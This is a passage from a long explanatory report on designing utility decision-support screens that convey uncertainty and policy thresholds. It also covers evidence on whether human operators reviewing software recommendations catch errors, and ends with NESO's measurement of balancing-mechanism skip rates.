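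Showing all of this at once would hide the few items that matter today. A sensible rule is to show an item on the first screen only if it could change the choice in this case. The age of the data usually doesn't matter, but it becomes urgent when the sensor nearest the suspected leak has sent no readings for two days.

Flags like this also help operators who have no experience with statistics. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in developing such systems from the start. Where that is impractical, it recommends either training them to interpret uncertainty or adding a layer that marks unreliable estimates.

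It also advises operators to act conservatively and trigger a safety barrier when uncertainty is high. That is reasonable for a plant with an independent emergency shutdown system, but it is harder to apply to power shutoffs. Cutting power also harms people, so high uncertainty alone doesn't show which action is cautious.

### Policy choices that look like design

The word "recommended" on a screen depends on the threshold as well as the pipe, though it looks like a finding about the pipe alone. The label is the same whether the utility would accept nine dry trenches to find one leak or only one dry trench.

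Colour bands have a similar effect. If red starts at 0.60, a pipe that scores 0.61 looks the same as one that scores 0.95 and different from one that scores 0.59. Whoever set the boundary decided which pipes would get attention, though they may have treated it as a choice about display.

A default setting determines what happens when nobody acts. Before a windstorm, the software might cut power at 5 p.m. unless an officer cancels, or leave it on unless an officer orders a shutoff. Whoever chooses the default is judging whether it is worse to cut power unnecessarily or to leave it on when it should be cut.

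A list that stops at the number of pipes the crews have time for can look like a technical result, even though the cut-off reflects a shortage of staff. An operator who never sees the next pipe may assume that it is sound.

Developers make some of these choices when they decide how the software calculates the score. *Wildfire Risk Metric Impact on Public Safety Power Shut-off Cost Savings* (2024) criticises earlier shutoff models for using the average of the highest 10% of fire-risk values recorded on each line over two seasons. Suppose a line has a risk value of 20 on nine days out of ten and 90 on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 27, but the models would give it 90. This method strongly favours avoiding fires, but an operator who sees only the result can't tell.

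A single score can also cover situations that need different responses. PG&E multiplies ignition probability by fire potential, according to its slides published by ESIG, an association of energy engineers. A windy spring day with a high chance of sparks and damp vegetation could therefore have the same score as a still, hot day with dry vegetation. Clearing branches from the line would help more in the first case, so an operator needs to see both factors.

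Planning models may not let operators adjust such choices. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) reports that many models for planning shutoffs treat the wildfire risk forecast as certain, and that some others allow for uncertainty but give operators no way to adjust how the model handles it. The paper's own approach weights outages by a social vulnerability index. A utility that adopts it is deciding that an hour without power matters more in some neighbourhoods than in others, which may be a good policy.

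Utilities make different choices in similar weather. Carlson's *Operational Weather Forecasting Dynamic Decision Making & Wildfire Mitigation* describes a forecast of strong east winds in Oregon's Willamette Valley in the summer of 2022. The indices resembled those before the windstorm behind the 2020 wildfires. Consumers Power, the small utility where Carlson works, sent line crews to the hazardous areas and had dispatchers ready to cut power remotely. It kept watching the weather and left the power on. Other utilities in the region shut off power, some starting at 3 a.m. Dangerous conditions did not develop in Consumers Power's area.

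A red warning would not have led to the same action everywhere, because each utility has to decide how to respond. The other utilities weren't necessarily wrong, since their lines and local winds may have differed.

### The remedy, and one case on two screens

The remedy is to show the threshold next to the recommendation, along with its owner, date and reason and the cases just below it. For a leak, this takes two lines:

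> The system recommends digging where the chance of a leak is above 10%. The network manager set this threshold on 3 March 2026 because a missed leak costs nine times as much as a dry trench. Station Road (9.6%), Canal Street (9.1%) and Park View (8.8%) are just below it.

The operator can see from the owner's name whom to ask. The date helps her notice that repair prices have risen since March, or that engineers have replaced the model. She can dispute the reason, which she couldn't do if the screen said only "recommended". The cases just below the boundary show whether it separates clearly different pipes or falls among many similar ones. If Station Road's interval runs from 4 to 20%, the difference between 9.6 and 10% is meaningless, and a technician who is already nearby might as well listen there too.

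The same approach works for the two groups of pipes. A poor screen gives an engineer no reason to hesitate. It has a red row for group A, labeled "recommended", an amber row for group B, and a large "Approve plan" button. The plan takes effect on Friday if nobody objects.

A better screen shows the failures, the intervals and the 64% chance that A is worse. Below them, it shows that the budget covers one group, that the head of asset planning set this limit on 12 January, and that B is the first group excluded. Two flags mark the missing repair log for B and the suspect valve near A. The buttons for choosing A, choosing B and requesting the log are the same size. If nobody chooses by Friday, the decision goes to the head of asset planning and no work starts.

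The second screen leads reviewers to consider the cost and cause of failures, which they might never do with the first. Averaging over the plausible rates gives 5 expected failures per 100 pipe-years for A and 4 for B. If a failure in B would cost more than 1.25 times as much as one in A, perhaps because B supplies a hospital, the utility should replace B first. If the valve caused A's failures, new pipes may soon fail too, so the utility should repair the valve first.

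### What people do with uncertain forecasts

Better information doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments in which 296, 314 and 312 members of the public played a grid operator in an area of high fire danger. Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast band for the next hour. Participants decided whether to switch off a circuit in case the wind exceeded 50 mph.

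A correct decision earned 5 cents and every shutoff cost 2 cents. Leaving the circuit on cost 10 cents if the wind exceeded the limit. With these payments, a shutoff is the better choice on average when the chance of excessive wind is above 35%.

In the first experiment, some charts had a caption stating that the forecasters had low confidence. This caption made participants more likely to switch off the circuit when the chance of excessive wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50 or 75%. Both changes led people away from the better-paid choice, because the outcomes followed the probabilities in the charts. A caption stating high confidence made little difference at most risk levels.

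The low-confidence caption seems to have made people less sure what to do rather than more cautious. An earlier study, *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021), found that adding low forecaster confidence led to more conservative judgements, but its participants allocated resources using a different kind of chart. A designer therefore can't count on a "low confidence" label to push operators towards the safer action. In actual operation, the label might also give operators accurate information that the band leaves out, so ignoring it could be a mistake.

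In the other two experiments, Fygenson and colleagues expressed confidence through symbols or the appearance of the forecast band. Most versions affected decisions much as text did. Participants associated red, yellow and green more with danger than with uncertainty, so an operator could mistake a red mark meant to flag doubtful data for a warning of high wind. A "medium" level of confidence had no consistent effect compared with "high", so it may only add clutter.

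These participants were not experts, and a few cents can't reproduce the stakes of a real shutoff. The preprint *Decisions in the Balance* (2026) compared 15 visual and five text versions of the same wind forecasts in a similar task, then tested professional grid operators who had experience with real shutoffs. Different charts of the same forecasts could lead to very different decisions. People relied mainly on how wide the band looked and whether any part of it crossed the limit. The operators were more cautious overall but responded to the same visual cues. The effect persisted in two of the experiments where people could choose or combine several kinds of chart.

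A designer who picks the width of the band on a forecast chart can in effect set the threshold for a shutoff. Suppose an operator shuts off the power whenever the band crosses the 50 mph line. A band that covers the middle 50% of forecasts crosses the line when the chance of excessive wind is above 25%, and one that covers the middle 95% crosses it when the chance is above 2.5%. By the cost formula, acting on the first band implies that a miss is three times as bad as a needless shutoff, and acting on the second implies that it is 39 times as bad. Earlier experiments that Fygenson and colleagues cite found that people made more cautious decisions with 95% bands than with 50% bands.

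The screen should therefore show which band it uses, and the owner of the threshold should approve that choice. Printing the probability of crossing the limit and the break-even probability side by side, next to the chart, would be safer still. The operator could then compare two numbers instead of judging the width of a shaded area.

Numbers don't avoid the problem entirely. *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) compared natural frequencies, such as "3 in 20", with icon arrays, which show the same proportion as marked symbols in a grid. The icon arrays could change how risky people thought the situation was, even though the information was identical. Frequencies are still attractive for operators, because they can check a statement like "3 of the last 20 digs at this score found no leak" against their own experience. But a utility should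 test whether decisions change before it switches between formats.

Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, found that fewer people chose to evacuate when maps showed risk through transparency, whatever colour the maps used. Adding clear borders removed only part of the effect. Faint areas probably look harmless, so transparency is a poor way to mark missing data on a map of fire risk or gas leaks.

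Smooth colour maps can hide readings an operator needs. *Reevaluating Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* (2023) tested 30 professional power-system research engineers on finding values outside the normal range. Contour maps, which blend measurements into continuous areas of colour, removed some extreme values and made such values harder to find. The engineers were also less confident with contour maps than with separate symbols for each measuring point. For example, a single substation with dangerously low voltage can disappear from a contour map when the software blends its reading with normal readings nearby.

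### Confidence, trust and an expert's second opinion

Users' confidence is an unreliable guide to the quality of a screen. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested three forecast designs with specialists in planning nurses' shifts. They felt more confident when the chart didn't show uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly improve confidence or trust. Confidence was also not significantly related to how well participants did the task. A utility that asks operators which screen they feel most confident using might therefore choose one that leaves out uncertainty.

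More information can also lead people to trust a system when they shouldn't. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults machine recommendations for comparing crowd sizes and identifying similar-looking animals. All four kinds of information they provided about the system increased trust in its recommendations. People accepted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right alone, even when they could see that the system wasn't confident. The study predates current AI systems and didn't involve utilities, but it suggests that an explanation can persuade people without helping them spot an error.

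A model's confidence score may be misleading, so researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tried adding an expert's judgement. Fallon, Yin and Anderson (2022), in *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, used a classifier that decides whether a disturbance on the eastern US grid was caused by a generator disconnecting or by something else. The classifier was right about 85% of the time.

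A specialist who had trained control-room operators first studied 62 events, each marked to show whether the classifier had got it right. He sorted them into groups and looked for features that seemed to cause errors. He then saw 62 unmarked events, estimated the chance that the classifier would be right about each, and gave a short reason. The classifier was wrong on 14 of the unmarked events.

| Score | How well it predicted whether the classifier was right |
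|---|---|
| Classifier's own score | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Expert's score | Not significant (p = 0.29) |
| Average of the two | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Novice's score | Not significant (p = 0.55) |
| Average of classifier's and novice's scores | Significant (p = 0.002) |

The expert's scores alone didn't help predict the classifier's errors. If anything, he gave slightly higher scores to events that the classifier got wrong, although this could easily be chance. Averaging his scores with the classifier's gave the smallest p-value, which Fallon and colleagues took as a sign that his knowledge added something. But a smaller p-value doesn't directly test whether the average predicts errors better. The study also had only one expert and 62 events, all from the data used to train the classifier.

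A later PNNL news release, *Want Better AI?* (2023), made the much stronger claim that a person's involvement had doubled the accuracy of the confidence score in some analyses. That may reflect later work that the team presented at a conference, but the 2022 results support only the conclusion that combining the scores is worth further study.

The expert's written reasons may be more useful than his scores. For one event, he noted that the classifier had been right in only 7 of 12 earlier cases with harmonic distortion, a ripple in the signal that an operator can look for herself. The count should come with a warning, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The figure is also probably too low, since the sample contained more errors than normal service would. Fallon and colleagues left it to the following year to test whether such reasons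 help operators.

### When there is time for only one answer

When an alarm is sounding, an operator may reasonably want one clear instruction instead of uncertainty intervals and explanations. Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021), in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, describe control rooms where three to five dispatchers work 12-hour shifts and handle many tasks at once. They warn that another display can do more harm than good, because it adds to the workload and takes time to learn.

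Other evidence supports this objection. PNNL's expert spent three hours on his 62 events, or almost three minutes on each, with his notes open on a second monitor. An operator who has only a minute can't do the same. The low-confidence caption in the wind experiments also made people less willing to switch off a circuit when they should have. In an emergency, this hesitation could be dangerous.

The objection is convincing about the amount of information on a screen in an emergency. It doesn't follow that the software should give the same firm answer whether its evidence is strong or weak. In *Misplaced Trust*, people followed wrong advice even when they knew that the system was unsure, so adding a small "low confidence" note to a firm recommendation would also be a weak safeguard. It is better for weak evidence to change the instruction itself. Instead of "Shut off circuit 12 (confidence: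 low)", the screen could show:

> The wind sensor on circuit 12 is offline. Call the observer at the ridge now. If there is no answer by 4:40 p.m., shut off the circuit.

The uncertainty is now a single step that the operator can carry out. Someone with authority must approve the final sentence in advance, because it determines what happens when nobody knows the wind speed. The threshold, its owner and its reason can be one step away, because nobody will debate the cost of an outage in the next minute, although the officer who reviews the event tomorrow may want to.

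The argument for a single answer is much weaker when there are hours or weeks to decide. An engineer choosing between two groups of pipes can easily spend five minutes on the intervals and the missing log. Better forecasts can also give staff enough warning that some decisions are no longer emergencies. DISTRIBUTECH's *500 Meters and 48 Hours*, a promotional summary of a talk at a utility trade event, describes a new wind-forecasting system at Xcel Energy, a US utility. It claims that the system gives 36 to 48 more hours of warning before dangerous wind. It also says that meteorologists can examine how the model has performed at each weather station, while operations staff get a single view of the forecast uncertainty. This is a sensible way to divide the detail.

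A utility can test the objection on its own staff by giving operators recorded cases on both kinds of screen, with a realistic time limit and some wrong recommendations. It should then compare how long they took, how many wrong recommendations they accepted and how many correct ones they refused. If the fuller screen only makes operators slower, the utility should remove items from it until that stops.

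## Whether human review catches errors

A clear screen helps only if the operator can recognise a wrong recommendation and reject it. Suppose a gas utility's software recommends lowering the pressure in one district because a sensor there has drifted and reads too high, when the real pressure is normal. If the operator follows the recommendation, the pressure may fall far enough to put out pilot lights, and technicians would have to visit every home to relight them safely.

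To catch this error, the operator needs a source of information other than the faulty sensor, such as a second gauge. She needs a few minutes to read it, enough experience to recognize normal night pressure, and the authority to reject the recommendation without waking a manager. She also needs a reason to look, because checking the gauge will feel like a waste of time if the last 300 recommendations were right.

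All five conditions have to hold in the same case. If each holds independently 90% of the time, all five hold together only 59% of the time. Giving operators the right to refuse meets only one of the five conditions.

### How review fails

Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation without the checks that would have exposed an error. It isn't necessarily due to laziness. If 299 of 300 nightly pressure recommendations are right, an operator who doesn't check the second gauge saves time and causes harm on only one night.

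Operators can also reject good advice, especially after frequent false alarms. For example, if the software recommended three unnecessary pressure reductions last winter, an operator may dismiss a fourth that is correct, leaving a main above its safe limit until morning. Telling operators to be more sceptical reduces over-reliance on the software but can lead them to reject more good advice, so a fair test of human review has to count both kinds of error.

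Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An electricity utility's software might reroute power after every ordinary fault, so operators rarely plan a switching sequence themselves. If an ice storm then cuts the software's contact with half the switches, the operators have to plan an unusually difficult restoration by hand, months after they last planned one.

An operator can be blamed for a result she had no realistic chance of changing. Suppose she approves a pressure reduction that a gas utility's software recommended, and customers' pilot lights go out. The utility can truthfully report that an operator approved the reduction. But if she had 30 seconds to decide and no access to a second gauge, her approval didn't make the decision any safer and only drew attention away from whoever bought the software or neglected the sensor it relied on.

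### Six operators and a plan for the wrong place

In *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016) tested six working operators from Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility, on a simulator that modeled the utility's own network. The decision-support software locates a fault, isolates the damaged section and proposes switching steps to restore power to everyone else. Each operator worked through five outages in random order, three with the software's plans and two without. A former operator played the field crews by telephone.

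In most cases the operators used the plan as a guide and did the switching themselves instead of letting the software carry it out. The researchers found no strong evidence that the plans shortened outages.

The most useful result on human review came by accident, when the software displayed a plan for a different scenario in one session, with switching at a location unrelated to the outage. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice the error, undo the changes and start work on the real fault. On a live network, the mistaken switching could have cut off customers who still had power.

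One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and six people are too few for reliable statistics. The operators had also only just learned to use the software, which could explain both their caution and the slow discovery. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend introducing such tools gradually so that operators can learn when to trust them. But as operators come to trust a tool more, they have less reason to question a bad plan.

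The trial also shows why speed is a poor measure of a reviewer. The slowest participant was the only one with both high expertise and good knowledge of that part of the network. He made sure he understood every suggestion, although he also struggled with the new interface. The consistently fastest participant was a novice in both respects. Even the time to full restoration can mislead. In one scenario, two operators restored the last customer at nearly the same time, but one had reconnected the other customers much faster. Burnham and colleagues therefore preferred to total the minutes customers spent without power.

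The researchers also worked through an invented storm in which two lines fail. The software deals with one fault at a time, so its first plan moves customers onto the line that fails next. An operator who expects more damage waits for the storm to pass and restores power differently. The researchers chose the details to produce this result, so the example shows how an operator's knowledge could help, but not how often it does.

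### One operator and a tool that cut off customers too readily

Researchers at PNNL studied contingency analysis, in which operators work out what would happen if one piece of equipment failed and prepare a response. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports their pilot, in which a single participant solved seven scenarios on a standard test grid, with and without advice from an early neural-network prototype.

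The prototype too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and too rarely recommended increasing generation. The participant recognised this systematic fault and found a response to every scenario without cutting anyone off, though a few of his solutions left equipment outside its limits. He had a printed manual, a simulator for testing his ideas and no other duties, advantages that many reviewers lack.

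He took longer with the tool in four of the seven scenarios, and nearly twice as long in one. This is weak evidence that the tool slowed him down, because the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. In three of those four scenarios, he also used the tool first and solved the same scenario without it on another day, so he may have been faster the second time because he remembered what to do. He reported that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself, partly because the tool identified substations by number and operators know them by name.

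He also seemed to reject the tool without good reason. In two scenarios he solved the problem with less drastic changes to the grid when he had the tool, but he still trusted it less than the manual. His distrust is understandable when the tool so often proposes a last resort, but it means that a few recurring faults in the software can keep a utility from benefiting from its good advice.

The participant made one of the mistakes himself. He found a complete solution in the simulator's study mode, then left out a step on the console that represented the real grid because he wrongly felt confident that fewer actions would be enough. A reviewer who had approved the plan in study mode would have missed the omission, so someone also has to check the network after the action.

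### Alarm floods and AI support

In a larger trial, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025) asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had basic alarms, the second had prioritised alarms, and the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had everything the third had, plus AI support that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover.

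In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster than the third group. In the hardest scenario, which set off a flood of alarms, AI support made no significant difference to the error rate, but prioritising the alarms reduced it. The researchers then fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in that scenario.

| Model | Basic alarms | Prioritised alarms | With on-screen procedures | With AI support |
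|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Participants with AI support did worse than those who had only prioritised alarms according to the first model, but did best according to the second. Both models use the same experiment, so a utility couldn't responsibly cite it as evidence that AI support helps or harms people during an alarm flood.

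The researchers also used the simulator's logs to predict whether someone would fail. Their better model was right 89.5% of the time and recognised 78% of the failures, whereas always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time. The number of alarms was among the strongest predictors, but a wrong response sets off further alarms, so this number is partly a result of the error it is meant to predict. A control room would need a model that works on the first few minutes of an incident, while a supervisor can still help. The trial compared kinds of support and didn't test whether people catch wrong advice.

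### Why review can make good software worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
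|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

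Some arithmetic shows why it is so hard to improve on good software. Suppose 5% of 600 recommendations are wrong, which is 30. A reviewer catches half of them but also rejects 5% of the 570 correct ones. She prevents 15 errors and adds about 29, so the total rises from 30 to about 44. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that she catches, and f the share of correct ones that she rejects, review reduces the number of errors only when

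c × e > f × (1 − e)

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer must be at least 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one for at least half of the rejections to be right. The reviewer has to be more discriminating as the software improves, and if only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the ratio rises to 99.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right action. If wrongly accepting a recommendation does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the same reviewer prevents the equivalent of 150 small errors and introduces 29. Review is therefore much easier to justify for dangerous actions than for routine ones.

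### How far the results apply to trained operators

Results in the meta-analysis varied widely, and the participants included doctors, students and people paid for small online tasks. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Neither did the type of participant, which is a reason not to assume that professional training solves the problem. The clinicians who treated a withheld prediction as good news and the grid operators influenced by the width of a forecast band were also professionals.

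But the experiments leave out much of what makes an operator useful. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, usually with the same information. An operator who can telephone a crew is better placed to catch errors, as were the air traffic controllers who could check warnings against the radar picture.

The operators in Vermont and the PNNL participant also used their tools for a few days at most, and their wariness might not last through a year of good recommendations. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design trials of such repeated use. Until utilities run these trials, it seems reasonable to expect effects in the same direction as the laboratory results, but not to assume they will be the same size. Review is more promising where operators would outperform the software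 on their own, for instance because they know about work in progress at a substation, than where they would have to outperform it at a calculation such as searching millions of grid layouts.

### Oversight as a false assurance

Many laws treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewer can do the job. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. He concluded that, according to most research, people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect.

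His second criticism is that such a requirement can make things worse, because it can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the staff who use it. A utility would do the same if it bought valve-control software with a known fault and dealt with the fault by writing "the operator must approve" in the manual.

Green mainly discusses courts, police and welfare offices, which are imperfect comparisons for utilities. A judge who detains a defendant never learns what the person would have done if released, but a crew that digs a trench learns whether there was a leak. Utilities can therefore often measure whether their reviewers were right, which makes it harder to excuse those that haven't tried.

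The meta-analysis also complicates his conclusion, because it found that people with AI did better on average than people alone. An operator with software may well improve on the old manual process even if she rarely catches the software's errors. A person may also be essential when the software stops working, and average accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't measure how well people handle such failures. In PNNL's hardest scenario, the usual analysis program couldn't produce a result, and the participant had to rely on the manual and, in one of his two attempts, the prototype.

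Green would let agencies keep using algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. His criticism applies to judgements people make when an algorithm produces a particular result, not to a threshold that a manager spends weeks setting, and his proposal would add to that second kind of control. For a utility, the practical test is whether it can say what share of wrong recommendations its operators catch in the time they have.

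### Six hundred alerts in a shift

An operator who receives 600 alerts in a 12-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, with no time for other work. If telephone calls, switching and handovers take half the shift, 36 seconds remain for each alert. The PNNL expert who took almost three minutes to assess each disturbance would need about 29 hours to assess 600.

Alerts also don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each takes exactly 60 seconds to review. The operator is then busy for a share ρ = 60/72 of the time, or 83%. By the standard formula for a single queue, the average alert waits

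60 × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) = 150 seconds

before she even starts on it. During a storm that brings 120 alerts in an hour, she can spend 30 seconds on each or let the backlog grow.

Reviewing fewer cases may catch more errors. In another invented example, 12 of the 600 recommendations are wrong, and the operator has five hours for review. If she spreads the time evenly, she has 30 seconds per alert and catches perhaps 30% of the errors, or about 4. If the utility instead selects the 100 riskiest alerts and 8 of the errors are among them, she has three minutes for each alert and might catch 80% of those 8, or about 6. The utility must then openly accept that nobody will review the other 500 before the software acts or the recommendation lapses, although much of the review at 30 seconds per alert might have been a formality anyway.

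### Improving review and testing it

An operator can record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. If the two disagree, she has a reason to look again. The experiment with animal photographs gives this some indirect support, because seeing the model's guess made people less accurate. But it didn't test this remedy, because nobody had to commit to an answer and then compare it with the model's. Making a separate judgement also takes time, so it is practical for a shutoff planned hours ahead or a week's list of excavations, but not for 600 alerts.

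Planted test cases directly measure whether reviewers catch errors. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A utility could add a recommendation with a known fault, such as a switching plan for the wrong feeder, and block it from reaching the network if the operator accepts it. The wrong plan in Vermont was in effect an accidental test of this kind, but a utility needs many more than one. If operators catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

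A test that plants errors should also include unusual recommendations that are correct, because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted errors will probably be more frequent than real ones, which may make operators check more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate should be treated as optimistic. The results are more useful for fixing the review process than for ranking staff. For example, if every operator misses the same planted error, the screen probably lacks the information they needed.

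A second reviewer for high-stakes actions may catch few additional errors if both reviewers look at the same screen, because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all errors don't show on the screen, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. One reviewer catches 40% of all errors, and two catch 48%. The second reviewer should therefore have different information. Burnham and colleagues observed that Vermont's operators can see the whole network but have only an abstract picture of a fault, while the crew can see the damage itself. Someone in the crew may be a better second reviewer of a switching plan near a broken line than a colleague at the next desk.

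Sampling accepted recommendations finds errors that everyone missed. Without it, the utility mostly studies the cases that operators questioned. If operators accept 12,000 recommendations in a year and an engineer later finds 4 errors in a random sample of 200, the best estimate is 240 wrong acceptances that year, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 600. Sampling comes too late to prevent those errors, but it shows the utility how reliable operators' acceptances are. It works only if the engineer can check the recommendations against field results or a fresh calculation, since rereading the same screen would repeat the original mistake.

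Regular manual practice is the most direct way to counter loss of skill. The interviews at Green Mountain Power suggested that an expert operator typically has seven to nine years in the control room and experience of many kinds of events. If software handles the ordinary faults, new operators will need to get some of that experience elsewhere. The PNNL pilot offers limited evidence that practice helps. When the participant repeated three scenarios without the tool, he needed 59 to 68% less time than at first. Part of this improvement came from remembering the scenarios, and he later solved one so quickly from memory that the researchers couldn't collect enough data to measure his workload. A utility should therefore vary the faults in its drills and sometimes switch off the software without warning on the simulator, so that operators practise diagnosing problems as well as recalling solutions.

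## Recording and measuring overrides in electricity dispatch

Drills and planted errors test operators under artificial conditions. A utility can also learn from live service by comparing what its operators did with what the computed order called for. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain, publishes such a comparison daily, with data going back to December 2024.

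### The price order and a skip

NESO's control room corrects imbalances between electricity supply and demand through the balancing mechanism, a market in which the operators of power stations, batteries and other units set prices for changing their planned generation or consumption. An offer is a price for generating more or consuming less, and a bid is a price for generating less or consuming more. When the country is short of power, the cheapest response is to accept offers from the lowest price upwards until the shortfall is covered. A skip occurs when the control room uses a more expensive unit although a cheaper one could have met the same need.

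Suppose the control room needs an extra 100 megawatts for an hour, and four units offer 50 megawatts each. The figures are invented.

| Unit | Price per MWh | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (battery) | £60 | The line that would carry its power is full | Not used |
| B (battery) | £70 | Free to run | Not used |
| C (gas) | £90 | Free to run | Used |
| D (gas) | £110 | Free to run | Used |

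The control room should have used A and B on price alone. It used C and D instead, so the skip rate is 100%. But A's power would have overloaded the line, which justifies skipping it. Without A, the cheapest pair is B and C, so only B counts as skipped and the rate falls to 50%. Skipping B was avoidable, and using D in its place cost an extra £40 per megawatt-hour, or £2,000 for the hour.

Suppose B had been holding its power ready to respond automatically if the grid's frequency dropped. If B is also excluded, C and D were the cheapest units available, so the skip rate is zero. The control room's decision is the same in all three calculations, and only the list of available units differs.

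### How exclusions change the result

The method NESO developed with the consultancy LCP Delta calculates a skip rate for every five-minute period, separately for bids and offers. It adds up the volume of energy the control room accepted and finds the cheapest units that could have supplied it, which are called "in merit". Any in-merit volume that the control room did not accept counts as skipped, and the skip rate is the skipped volume divided by the accepted volume.

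The method then removes units in stages. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives the volumes left at each stage, and the last column shows the rates calculated from them.

| Stage | What the method removes | Accepted (TWh) | Skipped (TWh) | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22.6 | 14.5 | 64% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms, which can't produce more on request | 22.6 | 12.2 | 54% |
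| 2 | Units that need very long notice, and volume behind network constraints | 12.3 | 6.6 | 54% |
| 3 | Actions that the control room tagged as taken for network reasons | 8.9 | 4.3 | 48% |
| 4 | Volume that would reverse an earlier instruction | 8.9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| 5 | Units that need more than half an hour's notice, and pumped storage that would have to switch between pumping and generating | 5.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
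| 6 | Units providing mandatory frequency response, or moved into position for it | 3.8 | 1.4 | 37% |

Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they make the measure much narrower. Stage 5, which NESO uses for its headline rate, covers only 22% of the accepted volume. Stage 2 removes almost half of both the accepted and the skipped volume, so the rate hardly changes and does not show how many decisions were excluded.

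The result also depends on the denominator. The "Post System Action" rate, which NESO has renamed the "Energy Balancing" rate, compares skips only with actions taken to balance supply and demand. The "All Balancing Mechanism" rate compares the same skips with all actions, including those taken to protect the network, so it is lower. Modo Energy (2025), a market analyst, reports that the stage 2 rate for battery bids was 61% on the first measure and 38% on the second.

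There are also two ways to calculate the skip rate for one technology. NESO's *Skip Rate Forum* (2025) gives an example with 200 megawatt-hours of balancing actions. One type of unit has 40 megawatt-hours in merit, and the control room skips 10 of them. The technology-specific rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the relative rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. For battery offers in January 2025, NESO's indicative figures were 45% for the technology-specific rate and 8% for the relative rate. A battery owner will care about the technology-specific rate because it is closer to their own chance of losing work. The relative rate better shows which technologies account for most of the skipped volume.

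### The battery owners' complaint

In 2024, leading battery developers signed an open letter claiming that the control room was ignoring their batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. LCP Delta's analysis of January to July 2024 supported their claim. On the Post System Action measure, the control room skipped 81% of in-merit battery offers and 77% of in-merit battery bids, compared with 46% of offers and 51% of bids across all technologies.

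NESO conceded much of the complaint in its reply. It wrote that its systems had not always kept pace with the growth of new technologies, and that the difficulty of fitting storage into old software had limited how much storage was used. It also argued that a skip was not necessarily inefficient, because many skips were due to network limits, or to how long a unit could run and how fast it could change output. Its own first estimate of the skip rate, 20 to 25% for offers and 25 to 30% for bids, was far lower than LCP Delta's figures but did not contradict them, because it was the All Balancing Mechanism rate for all technologies over five days in November.

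Part of the problem was the work needed to instruct many small units. An engineer short of time could get 300 megawatts with one instruction to a gas plant, but would need a dozen instructions to get it from a dozen batteries. The Open Balancing Platform, which NESO introduced in December 2023, calculates a set of instructions for batteries and other small units and can send hundreds of them with a single command. NESO's *Skip rates* reports that the average daily volume from batteries rose more than fivefold between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025. The battery fleet was also growing, so the platform did not cause all of the increase.

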